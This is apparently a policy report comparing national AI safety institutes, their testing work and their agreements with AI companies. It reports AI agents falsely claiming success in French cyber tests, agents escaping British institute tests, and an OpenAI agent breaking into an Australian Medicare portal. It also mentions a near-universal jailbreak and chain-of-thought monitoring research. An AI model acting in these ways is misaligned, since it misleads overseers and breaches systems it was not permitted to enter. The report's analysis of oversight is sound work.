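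Each institute could benefit from the other's strengths. Anyone can download and criticise Japan's tool, but so far it has produced little public information about any particular model. South Korea has results for dozens of models, though few outsiders can check them. The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants. According to Akinai's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026), the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, including red-teaming of multimodal models.

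The public in both countries has had little part in this. Shortly before the Korean institute's second anniversary, its director warned in an interview that AI could harm even people who never use it (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He said a country that had decided to become an AI society also needed a place where people could take their new worries about it.

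## Can existing institutions do the work without a new laboratory, as in France and India?

France and India both announced AI safety institutes in early 2025, and neither built a laboratory. They chose a federated form, in which a small central office sets priorities and hands the work to existing bodies. India calls its version "hub and spoke". The French institute has tested advanced models, though it took almost two years to publish its first results. The Indian institute has a clear method for choosing projects and partners, but there is little evidence of what those projects and partners have delivered.

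### Four French bodies under two supervisors

The French institute, INESIA (the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security), began on 31 January 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at one of its members, said that INESIA had no legal personality. That makes it closer to a standing agreement than an organisation. Its four members are:

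- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.
- Inria, the national computer science institute, which coordinates the research side of France's AI strategy.
- LNE, the national measurement laboratory. It has specialised in testing AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations, according to LNE (2025).
- PEReN, a team in the economy ministry with expertise in digital regulation.

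Two government services steer them. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) looks after the state's security interests, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is the economy ministry's department for business.

INESIA mainly gave a name and a common strategy to cooperation that had already started. In May 2024, LNE and Inria had agreed to set up a joint programme on AI evaluation. A week after INESIA's launch, ANSSI presented a guide to the cyber risks of AI that the other three members and 19 foreign partners had co-signed. The institute was too new to have produced it. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a dossier from the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls INESIA a first in Europe, although Britain had announced its institute fifteen months earlier.

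Le Voyer said INESIA would support research, help regulators apply the EU's AI Act, and compare the performance and reliability of AI systems. It would cover every kind of system that the Act regulates, so its methods might apply to software that ranks job applicants as well as to chatbots. Inria also planned a public ranking of how well models perform in French, with several partners including LNE and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the test questions would come from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam.

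INESIA presented narrower work at a scientific meeting on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyber-attacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and how models respond to competing narratives in public debate. INESIA treats all four as questions of national security. It still supports the AI Act, but its first results look more like the British institute's than Le Voyer's description suggests.

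### A road tunnel with an AI at the controls

The work on cyber-attacks best shows how INESIA handles a task. The SGDSN and DGE, which steer the institute, want to know how much advanced models could help someone attack a computer system, so that the state can adapt its defences. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN, but not LNE, ran the tests and wrote a joint technical report, which the SGDSN published on the day of the meeting. INESIA's findings are then used in official advice on protecting computer systems, including advice for organisations that want to use AI agents.

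The tests covered several very different problems, according to *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026). One involved flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. In another, AI models took control of the ventilation fans in a replica of a road tunnel. Such fans clear smoke during a fire, so an attacker who controlled them could endanger people. Zero Energy, the British range, imitated a company's computer network, where the main danger is theft or disruption.

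The models in these tests also produced false reports of success, so testers cannot score a model by its own report and have to check whether the fan really changed speed. The British hacking test also required proof of success. Outside the laboratory, false reports waste the time of criminals who believe them, but also of security teams that ask a model to find flaws and then have to investigate imaginary ones.

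ANSSI's summary of the work does not name the models or explain how the testers obtained them, so it is unclear how much the results show about cooperation with companies. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, but access to an unreleased American model with its filters off would mean that INESIA had earned the kind of trust that Britain's institute has.

Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the material from 7 December as INESIA's first publications. They came 22 months after INESIA's launch, about as long as the Canadian institute took to publish its first blog post. A technical report on original tests is more substantial than a blog post, but the French bodies also started with more experience.

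### A privacy tool from the same agencies

On the same day, some of these bodies released a second product, PANAME, in a partnership led by CNIL, France's data protection authority, which is not part of INESIA. CNIL had launched the project in June 2025 with ANSSI, PEReN and a research programme led by Inria.

PANAME started from a legal problem. A model can memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them to strangers. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) recalls that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reproduce such data. European data protection authorities decided in December 2024 that privacy law therefore applies to many models trained on personal data. A developer who wants to show that a model falls outside the law will usually have to prove that it resists attacks of this kind, according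 to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025). CNIL (2026) reports that there was no standard way to program the tests, so the partners set out to build a free software library that would make testing cheaper and more consistent.

One common privacy test is membership inference. A tester takes, say, 1,000 personal records, half of which the developer used in training, and tries to work out which half from the model's behaviour. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. An attack that identified ten records with certainty and guessed the other 990 would be right about 50.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, yet ten people would have lost their privacy. A shared method helps because two testers can reach opposite conclusions from the same attack if one reports the average and the other the worst cases.

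CNIL had planned for 18 months of work, and the partners released the first version on time. Existing agencies can evidently build a useful tool together, perhaps without a central institute, when the problem is well defined and one of them needs the answer for its own work. A central institute is more useful for subjects such as biological weapons, which no single agency fully covers, and for dealing with foreign governments and companies that want one point of contact.

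### Mistral, French industry and the state

At the end of October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, its most advanced model. Rakt (2026), in *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?*, argues that because the model is good at programming, France can rely less on American and Chinese technology to find and repair software flaws. The same skill would interest an attacker, so INESIA has good reason to test the model. Because the weights are public, it can do so without asking Mistral.

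There is too little evidence to say whether INESIA has tested Mistral Large 4, or whether Mistral gives it access to models before release. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation in order to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Mensch was criticising American rivals, and his company might still prefer a French tester to a foreign one.

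The state is also a customer for French AI. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government barred civil servants from using ChatGPT and required them to use a French model. One of INESIA's two supervisors, the DGE, exists to help business. South Korea's institute attracted suspicion because the ministry overseeing it was also backing some of the models it tested, and INESIA could face the same doubts. Publishing results for French and foreign models side by side would be a good way to answer them.

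Other French companies work on trustworthy AI through separate channels. SystemX, a technology research institute near Paris, launched a project in June 2026 to develop methods for checking generative AI, using about ten industrial cases. SystemX's *IA industrielle et responsable* (2026) says the methods should comply with the AI Act. The project overlaps with INESIA's original remit. INESIA's stated aims for 2027 include closer ties with other French organisations that evaluate AI.

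### India's hub and its cells

India's institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that pays for much of the country's AI development. The founding announcement, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, describes a hub that universities, research bodies and private companies would join to take up projects that use Indian data and reflect the country's languages and social conditions. This arrangement is more open than the French one, because INESIA's members are all public bodies.

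In 2025 the hub invited organisations to apply by 9 June to become partners. TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* lists universities, start-ups, large companies, government departments and policy think tanks among the eligible applicants. Each successful applicant would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" within its own organisation, according to IndiaAI's call. The hub would then divide up the work and could change a partner's tasks as needs changed. It would consider each partner's expertise, the areas where the partner had offered to help and its detailed proposal, according to fundsforNGOs.

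The partners' cells would give the hub access to many specialists without the hub hiring them. But a cell's staff would work for a university or company with its own priorities. A start-up that sells AI might also write tests for the market it sells in, a problem Japan's working groups share.

The mission funds projects through separate competitions. It chose the first eight in October 2024, before the institute existed. NDTV reported that their subjects included bias, privacy, methods for explaining an AI system's decisions, and tools for auditing algorithms. The winners included the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Roorkee, and a defence university working with a private company.

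A second competition opened on 10 December 2024 and attracted more than 400 proposals. Advised by a committee with members from several sectors, the mission selected five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. These projects include work on bias audits and on testing how well AI systems resist attack. The bureau published the result in October 2025, ten months after the competition opened. The number of proposals shows that many people in India want to do this work. It also suggests that money or the capacity to supervise projects was scarcer than ideas, although many of the proposals may have been weak.

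### One Indian project, from the centre and back

Machine unlearning, one of the first eight subjects, shows what the centre and a member each have to do. If a hospital's chatbot has memorised a patient's records, the developer cannot simply delete them, because training spreads information across billions of numbers inside the model. Retraining the model without the records would solve the problem, but would be very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods are meant to alter the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the records.

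The IndiaAI Mission first picked the subject, invited proposals and chose a team. The researchers then had to develop a method and show that it works. Showing this is difficult because a model may stop revealing a record in response to one question but still reveal it when the question is reworded.

For the result to be useful to the government, the team would need to give its method to the hub. The hub would then ask a different partner to try it on models the team had not used, perhaps with a tool like PANAME. If the method worked on those models too, the government could recommend it to Indian developers. It is not clear whether any of this has happened. If results did not come back to the hub, it would be doing much the same job as a research funder like Canada's CIFAR.

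None of the eight subjects in the first competition was specifically about dangerous abilities in frontier models. Unlearning comes closest, since a developer could use it to remove knowledge of weapons as well as private data. These subjects make sense for a government worried about how AI treats hundreds of millions of its citizens, but they gave the first teams little practice in the kind of testing Britain does.

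Under the government's November 2025 AI governance guidelines, the institute is meant to provide technical expertise, not enforce rules. There is too little evidence to say how many cells were operating when India hosted the Delhi summit in February 2026, how many staff and how much funding they have had since, or what the 13 projects have achieved.

### Who is responsible, and who has the time?

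A federated institute is cheap to start because other budgets already pay for most of its people and equipment. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). That is roughly an eighth of what Britain gave its taskforce in 2023, though it excludes the salaries of staff at the four member bodies who work on INESIA's tests. The launch was still slow, coming more than two years after LNE and Inria announced their plan for an evaluation programme.

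Staff who also have other work have less time for AI testing. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products containing AI, and that in August it sought an outside review of its approach to future evaluations. Seeking a review is good practice and does not prove that the agency was short of people. But when a minister wants a model tested urgently, an agency with other duties has to decide what to put off, a choice that a laboratory with its own testers faces less often.

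Institutions can share work more easily than responsibility. When agents escaped from the British institute's tests in July 2026, one organisation stopped every run within an hour, investigated and published its mistakes. Three agencies running a test together would have to agree beforehand who watches the models, who can stop them and who reports an accident. France has an advantage because the SGDSN is close to the top of government and can settle disputes. India's hub would have to rely on its agreements with each university or company. Japan's institute, which also depends on many other bodies, has complained that its layers of governance slow it down.

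Access to frontier models may be the hardest problem. INESIA cannot sign a contract in its own name, so a member or a ministry would have to sign for it. Britain's institute is not a separate legal body either, but its testers all work for one ministry, so a developer knows who will handle its model. With a federation like INESIA, a developer would want to know which members could see the model and whether each could keep it secure. It would probably rather share the model with ANSSI alone than with a network of university groups.

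France can also draw on European law, since the EU's AI Office can demand records from developers and INESIA helps implement the AI Act. It is unclear whether the AI Office shares what it learns with INESIA. India has no such law, so its institute would have to rely on agreements with developers.

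## What do agreements with AI companies commit each side to, and do they weaken independence?

A government that cannot order a developer to give access to its models usually signs a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the company, a statement of intent that normally has no legal force. The published MOUs are short and deal mostly with investment and public services. None obliges a company to let anyone test a model before release. British testers have still had early access to many models, so the MOUs explain only a small part of how this cooperation works.

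### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed their memorandum on 1 April 2026. The published text (Australian Government, 2026) has five numbered sections, and only the second is about safety.

The first section mostly expresses goodwill. Anthropic promises to respect Australian law and values, saying it wants to keep public support for its investment. The promise adds little, since the company has to obey the law anyway.

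The safety section has two clauses. In clause 2.1, the parties plan "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand what new models can do and what risks they pose. The clause sets no minimum, so two meetings a year would satisfy it, as would months of access to an unreleased model. In clause 2.2, Anthropic agrees to "explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to work with its universities, including on safety research.

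Under the third section, on the economy, the two sides will use Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models, to study AI's effects on natural resources, farming, health care and finance. The government would struggle to get such data elsewhere, though it covers only one company's products. In one of the document's firmest promises, Anthropic also agrees to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres, which ministers had published nine days earlier.

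The fourth section is about forecasting how much infrastructure frontier AI will need in Australia and the wider region. The fifth covers start-ups, training and the public service. Under one of its clauses, Anthropic would help find uses for AI in government and help ensure that its models "reflect democratic values". These aims fit together badly, because the first is an opportunity to sell and a government would normally want someone other than the seller to check the second.

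In the closing terms, the parties state that they do not intend the memorandum to have legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, leaves the government free to deal with other companies, and commits neither side to any future arrangement. The parties may make separate arrangements on particular subjects, so Australia could still negotiate a detailed testing agreement.

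In its own announcement, Anthropic went further than the signed text. It called the work with Australia's institute "central" to the memorandum and promised to take part in "joint safety and security evaluations", a phrase that does not appear in the document. It also likened the arrangement to those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where it said "early access" and shared technical information had helped governments. The comparison with Japan is odd, because Japan's institute had reported only weeks earlier that its work on testing how people might misuse frontier models was still to come. The announcement commits Anthropic about as firmly as the memorandum does, since neither is binding and the company risks only its reputation in both cases.

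Australian ministers instead emphasised investment. The Australian Government's *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (2026) opened by welcoming AI investment and quoted Ayres saying the agreement showed "we are open for business". It mentioned the institute in one sentence. Anthropic also announced A$3 million in Claude credits for four research institutions, mostly for medical research and computing courses. None of the projects it described was about AI safety.

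### Britain's agreements become more specific

Britain published its first memorandum with an AI company on 14 February 2025, the day its institute changed its name. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI to help people find government information and services online. On safety, the company and the science ministry agreed to "continue their research collaboration" through the institute, continuing a relationship that already existed.

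The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. The last of its four sections covers safety. OpenAI and the government agreed to improve their understanding of what models can do and of the security risks, but the memorandum lists practical steps only as things this work "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.

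The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) is the most specific of the agreements. Google DeepMind agreed to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties did not define "priority", which could mean several weeks with an unreleased model or only being first to get access on release day. The phrase also leaves unclear whether testers get the version from before tuning, which they need to tell whether the model doesn't know an answer or is refusing to give it. The memorandum runs for 36 months and is the only one of the British and Australian texts with a time limit. Demis Hassabis signed for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but the party to the agreement is Google LLC, an American company based in Mountain View, California.

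The institute signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and joint publications. The first two research subjects are AI's effect on the economy and whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google DeepMind can help a great deal with the monitoring research because it knows how its own models produce that reasoning.

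### Looser arrangements elsewhere

Japan's agreements are about sharing information on methods. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the institute and Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate their own models. The summary does not include any promise that the institute will test a model itself. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes a similar agreement with OpenAI, from May 2026, to exchange views on benchmarks, cybersecurity and testing for particular industries.

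South Korea's agreements come closer to practical testing. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Korean institute and OpenAI will develop a way to assess safety that reflects Korean language and society. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, adds that they will share test methods for high-risk fields. It also reports that the institute and Anthropic agreed to cooperate on evaluating models and AI agents.

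South Korea and Japan have also joined an OpenAI programme that gives governments the company's latest models for cyber defence. DigitalToday reports that Korea's internet security agency, not its safety institute, handles the programme's day-to-day work. A country can therefore have privileged access to a model without its safety testers using it.

Singapore has separated business from safety more clearly than most. In May 2026 its Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed an agreement with OpenAI under which the company would commit more than S$300 million. The ministry listed the agreement's purposes as advancing applied AI, building talent and making AI more widely available, and did not include safety testing. The following month IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, signed an agreement with Microsoft on safety testing. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft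 to explore ways to test the safety* (2026) reports that the two would "explore ways to access" frontier models. They signed on 12 June, the day the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes Canada's memorandum with Cohere, a domestic company, as a non-binding agreement on using AI in public services. Cohere also agreed to research practical risks and better security safeguards with the Canadian institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. OpenAI's promises after the Tumbler Ridge shooting came in a letter and in meetings.

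| Agreement | Date | What it provides on models and testing |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research on capabilities and risks |
| UK–OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible new programme for sharing technical information |
| Japan–Anthropic | October 2025 | Exchange of evaluation methods |
| UK–Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Australia–Anthropic | April 2026 | Technical exchanges and collaboration |
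| Japan–OpenAI | May 2026 | Exchange of views on testing and cybersecurity |
| South Korea–OpenAI | June 2026 | Exchange of methods and benchmarks |
| South Korea–Anthropic | June 2026 | Cooperation on evaluating models and agents |
| Singapore–Microsoft | June 2026 | Exploring ways to get access for testing |

### What the texts leave out

The British and Australian memoranda with frontier developers lack most of the terms a tester would care about. None gives a date by which the company must provide a model, or specifies which version. None requires a company to tell the government when one of its models causes an incident, a gap that became important when Australia received late notice of one involving OpenAI. (Australia's memorandum was with Anthropic, so it would not have covered OpenAI in any case.)

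The four memoranda also do not settle who controls the results. They have no rules on whether a company can read a report before publication, correct mistakes, remove details that would help an attacker, or block the report entirely. The first three are reasonable requests, but blocking the report would make the test much less useful to the public. The memoranda set no notice period for ending the cooperation either, so a company can stop whenever it likes.

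Some of these terms probably exist in private. Testers who handle unreleased models and switch off the models' filters almost certainly work under confidentiality rules, and the Australian text explicitly allows separate arrangements. But while the terms remain private, Parliament and the public cannot hold a company to them.

The governments' promises are even vaguer. They mostly agree to collaborate, explore and follow their own procurement law. The companies still get benefits such as regular contact with ministers, a public endorsement of their approach to safety, and an early view of where the government wants to use AI.

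### When companies gave access and when they did not

The most important British promise, which predates all of these documents, is the voluntary agreement developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly, a House of Commons committee raised concerns the next year about *Politico* reports that the institute had been unable to get access to some of the models.

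Access later improved. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. If he chose the word "core" deliberately, he left room for exceptions.

The US government had already forced Anthropic to interrupt access once, when the Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June against foreign access to Mythos and Fable, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let a select group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, but lifted the order only on 30 June. The European Union had won access after weeks of negotiation and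 lost it within days. Canada had joined Anthropic's programme for defending computer systems by 2 June, ten days before the order, according to Global News (2026).

In a later case, the company itself seems to have chosen to withhold access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company had declined to give the British institute the model before release, although similar American organisations had received it. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than usual, which made an outside test more valuable, even if the limited release reduced the danger.

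Anthropic had not responded to IT Pro's request for comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 and did not have Mythos 5.1 either, so Anthropic had not singled out Britain. Its reasons remain unclear, but it may have been anticipating the White House's request, later that month, that Anthropic and OpenAI let American agencies review new models before British testers did. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a justification for the request, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Mythos 5.1 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

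*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the White House's October reversal a big win for the UK. But having to wait for the Americans could do more damage than the short interruption suggests. Chatham House notes that a US executive order in June 2026 asked companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. If American agencies used all 30 days and British testers had to wait for them to finish, the British tests would begin on the day of release.

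None of this clearly broke a memorandum. Anthropic had agreed with Britain to continue research, but the agreement did not commit it to providing every model before release. Withholding Mythos 5.1 arguably went against the spirit of the Bletchley promise, but nobody could have enforced that promise. The public learned about the missed tests of 2024 and 2026 from newspapers. A list of major releases showing which ones the institute had tested beforehand would let outsiders judge whether companies were cooperating, without revealing test results.

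Outside Britain, there is little basis for judging whether companies have kept their agreements. Most of the other agreements were less than a year old in December 2026, and their published texts and summaries contain no promise of early access.

### Do these ties weaken the testers?

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) reported that critics already thought the institutes were too close to AI companies. One reason for concern is that the same agreements cover safety, investment and sales. In Britain the same ministry runs the institute, signs the memoranda and buys AI. After signing its 2025 memorandum with the ministry, Anthropic was chosen to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which Anthropic describes as building on the memorandum. Officials who want the assistant to succeed might not welcome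 a bad safety report on the model behind it. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argues more broadly that regulators who depend on a company's tools may favour that company in policy decisions.

The threat of losing access could have a similar effect even if no one mentions it. An institute whose reputation depends on testing the newest models has a reason to avoid annoying the companies that supply them. Adan and colleagues also point out that companies may be less willing to agree to tests if they know the results will reach other governments. The institute can then keep useful findings to itself to get access to the next model.

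Staff also link the British institute to AI developers. It hires from companies that pay more than it does, and a tester who hopes to move to one of them may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. But people who have trained frontier models know where to look for weaknesses, and a government that refused to hire them would run worse tests. The four memoranda contain no rule on how long a tester must wait before joining a company whose models they have examined.

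University researchers, who might otherwise check the institutes' work, also have ties to the companies. In July 2026 Anthropic promised Mila, Vector and Amii, the institutes at the centre of Canada's safety grants, $1 million each in credits for using Claude, according to Hemmadi (2026). Some of the work the credits support will be on AI trust and safety. The credits help by making research on Claude cheaper, but they also give researchers a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

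Companies may also use voluntary cooperation to prevent regulation. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, argued that Sam Altman was offering the Canadian government internal changes at OpenAI as a substitute for oversight. The government held back while it waited for information from OpenAI, but it introduced its bill to regulate chatbots in June, so if OpenAI was trying to avoid regulation, it gained a delay at most.

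### How governments answer the criticism

Governments can first cite the agreements themselves as evidence of their independence. Australia's agreement rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, procurement and grants. In Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind, both sides say they do not intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in future procurement. These clauses would help a rival company that complained about an unfair contract, but they do much less for a safety tester under pressure to soften a report, because they do not address who controls the findings.

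Buying from several companies is a more practical protection. Redbox, a British government tool for summarising documents, ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to IT Pro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. With three suppliers, the government could drop one whose model tested badly. Canadian Prime Minister Carney drew a similar lesson from the June export controls and called for "redundancy" and "diversification", according to Hemmadi's *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance* (2026). Using several suppliers makes a government less dependent on any one company, but it doesn't protect against US government decisions if the suppliers are all American. All three of Redbox's suppliers are American, and the White House's request in September covered two of them.

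Public money also gives the testers some independence. The British government pays for its institute, so if a developer stopped cooperating, the institute would lose access to that developer's models but could still pay its staff. The institute's Alignment Project is less independent of AI companies because it takes money from them.

The strongest reply is that without an agreement, a middle power might get no access at all. A middle power without a law can test open-weight models and products already on sale, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. A law could change that, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain needs one. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory power over access to models among ten gaps in British policy. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early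 access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

An earlier government plan would not have filled this gap. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary role. By November 2026, the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety.

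Some supporters of legislation still want to keep the institute out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, favours a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that making the testing institute a regulator would threaten its status as a "trusted, independent technical body". Companies may well speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. But the think tank means independence from the government's enforcement work, whereas the critics worry about independence from the companies. A separate regulator with the power to demand models for the institute to test would largely address both concerns. Keegan McBride, of the same think tank, doubts that the present arrangement will last, and The Next Web quotes his view that any British AI strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious".

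### Is there evidence of actual influence?

No public evidence shows that a company has made the British institute change or suppress a finding, or that a safety agreement won a company a contract it would otherwise have lost. The institute has also published results that its partners probably disliked, including accounts of unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In June 2026 the head of the institute's red team went further and said publicly that colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of an Anthropic model, a single method of bypassing its safeguards on almost any request. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this statement is believed to be connected to the US order that came days later. Anthropic said the order resulted from a "misunderstanding" about a possible jailbreak that was narrow, not universal. If the statement and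 the order were connected, the institute contributed to a shutdown that cut off every user of Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and of Fable 5 for a few days longer. That would give Anthropic a reason to be wary of British testers, but there is no evidence that it influenced the decision on Mythos 5.1.

This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because outsiders would not know if the institute had softened a report or never written one. The clearest documented case of company influence is in South Korea, where the institute's director has said that a developer may refuse to let its results be published. The policy is open, but it gives companies the control over findings that critics fear elsewhere. Britain and Australia could ease much of the suspicion by publishing their own rules on who sees a report before release and what a company may ask them to remove.

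## What happened when Australia's voluntary arrangements met a real incident?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia's AI safety institute then had no legal powers, and no Australian law specifically required AI developers to report such incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government. Two months later, ministers proposed a regulator that could fine AI companies. The delay is good evidence for a duty to report incidents, but weaker evidence against voluntary cooperation in general, because Australia seems never to have agreed with OpenAI on what the company should do when something went wrong.

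### A branch of the industry department

Australia signed the Seoul summit's declaration on AI safety in May 2024 but did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. Briefings to ministers, later released under freedom of information law, describe a small body. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), the institute is a branch of that department. It has A$29.8 million over four years, about A$7.5 million a year, which is far less than the British institute started with.

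The institute has four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks looks for new dangers and for harm that AI is already causing.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced models and does related research.
- AI Risk Advisory gives advice to agencies and regulators, and works with outside experts and the intelligence services.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from other public bodies and tracks what regulators do about the risks.

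In February 2026 officials told ministers that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. It would help existing regulators apply laws on subjects such as privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. This approach is reasonable for AI products that Australians use, since each probably falls under a regulator that knows the industry. It works less well when a model misbehaves inside an American company's training system, because there is no product or customer, and it is hard to say which regulator should act.

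The institute reaches business mainly through the National AI Centre, which promotes the responsible use of AI and turns the institute's findings into practical guidance. The centre already had contacts with companies, so the institute did not have to build its own. But this channel was for advising the many Australian firms that use AI, and a frontier developer with an urgent warning needed a way to reach the institute.

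Australia's AI Safety Institute works with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, and with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research organisation, on the risks of interacting AI agents. Agents that seem safe alone can cause problems together, as some did in the British institute's tests. The Australian institute also lists joint tests with the Network on data leaks, fraud and cyber threats from agents, and it has agreements with Britain and Canada.

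Officials planned to have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026. The agent entered the government website seven weeks after that date.

### From the break-in to the announcement

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, where anyone can look up figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, is responsible for the portal. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running training exercises to rate its models' performance. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the portal.

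Most of what outsiders know about the next three months comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services gave to parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
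| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

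The 84 days between the break-in and the email include two different failures. OpenAI had not recorded the incident for up to 55 days, and found it only when it went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The British institute responded to the alert about its own escaped agents that July in less than an hour. It was watching far fewer runs, but the comparison shows that better monitoring can shorten such delays.

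OpenAI knew about the incident for the other 29 days but did not tell the Australian government. It may have spent some of this time working out what the agent had done, but the notice it finally sent was only five paragraphs long and went to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian* and Reuters, also reports that OpenAI used AI to help write the notice.

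The two delays need different remedies. If a law had required OpenAI to report the incident within three days of finding it, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened the first 55 days, before OpenAI found the incident, unless it also required the company to monitor its agents more closely.

### What the agent took

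OpenAI and the government both say they have found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal or patient records. It did get aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. In its email, OpenAI said the model had also read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, but that it had found no sign that the model had deleted data or kept a way back in. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information has since become public. Albanese called the direct consequences "minor".

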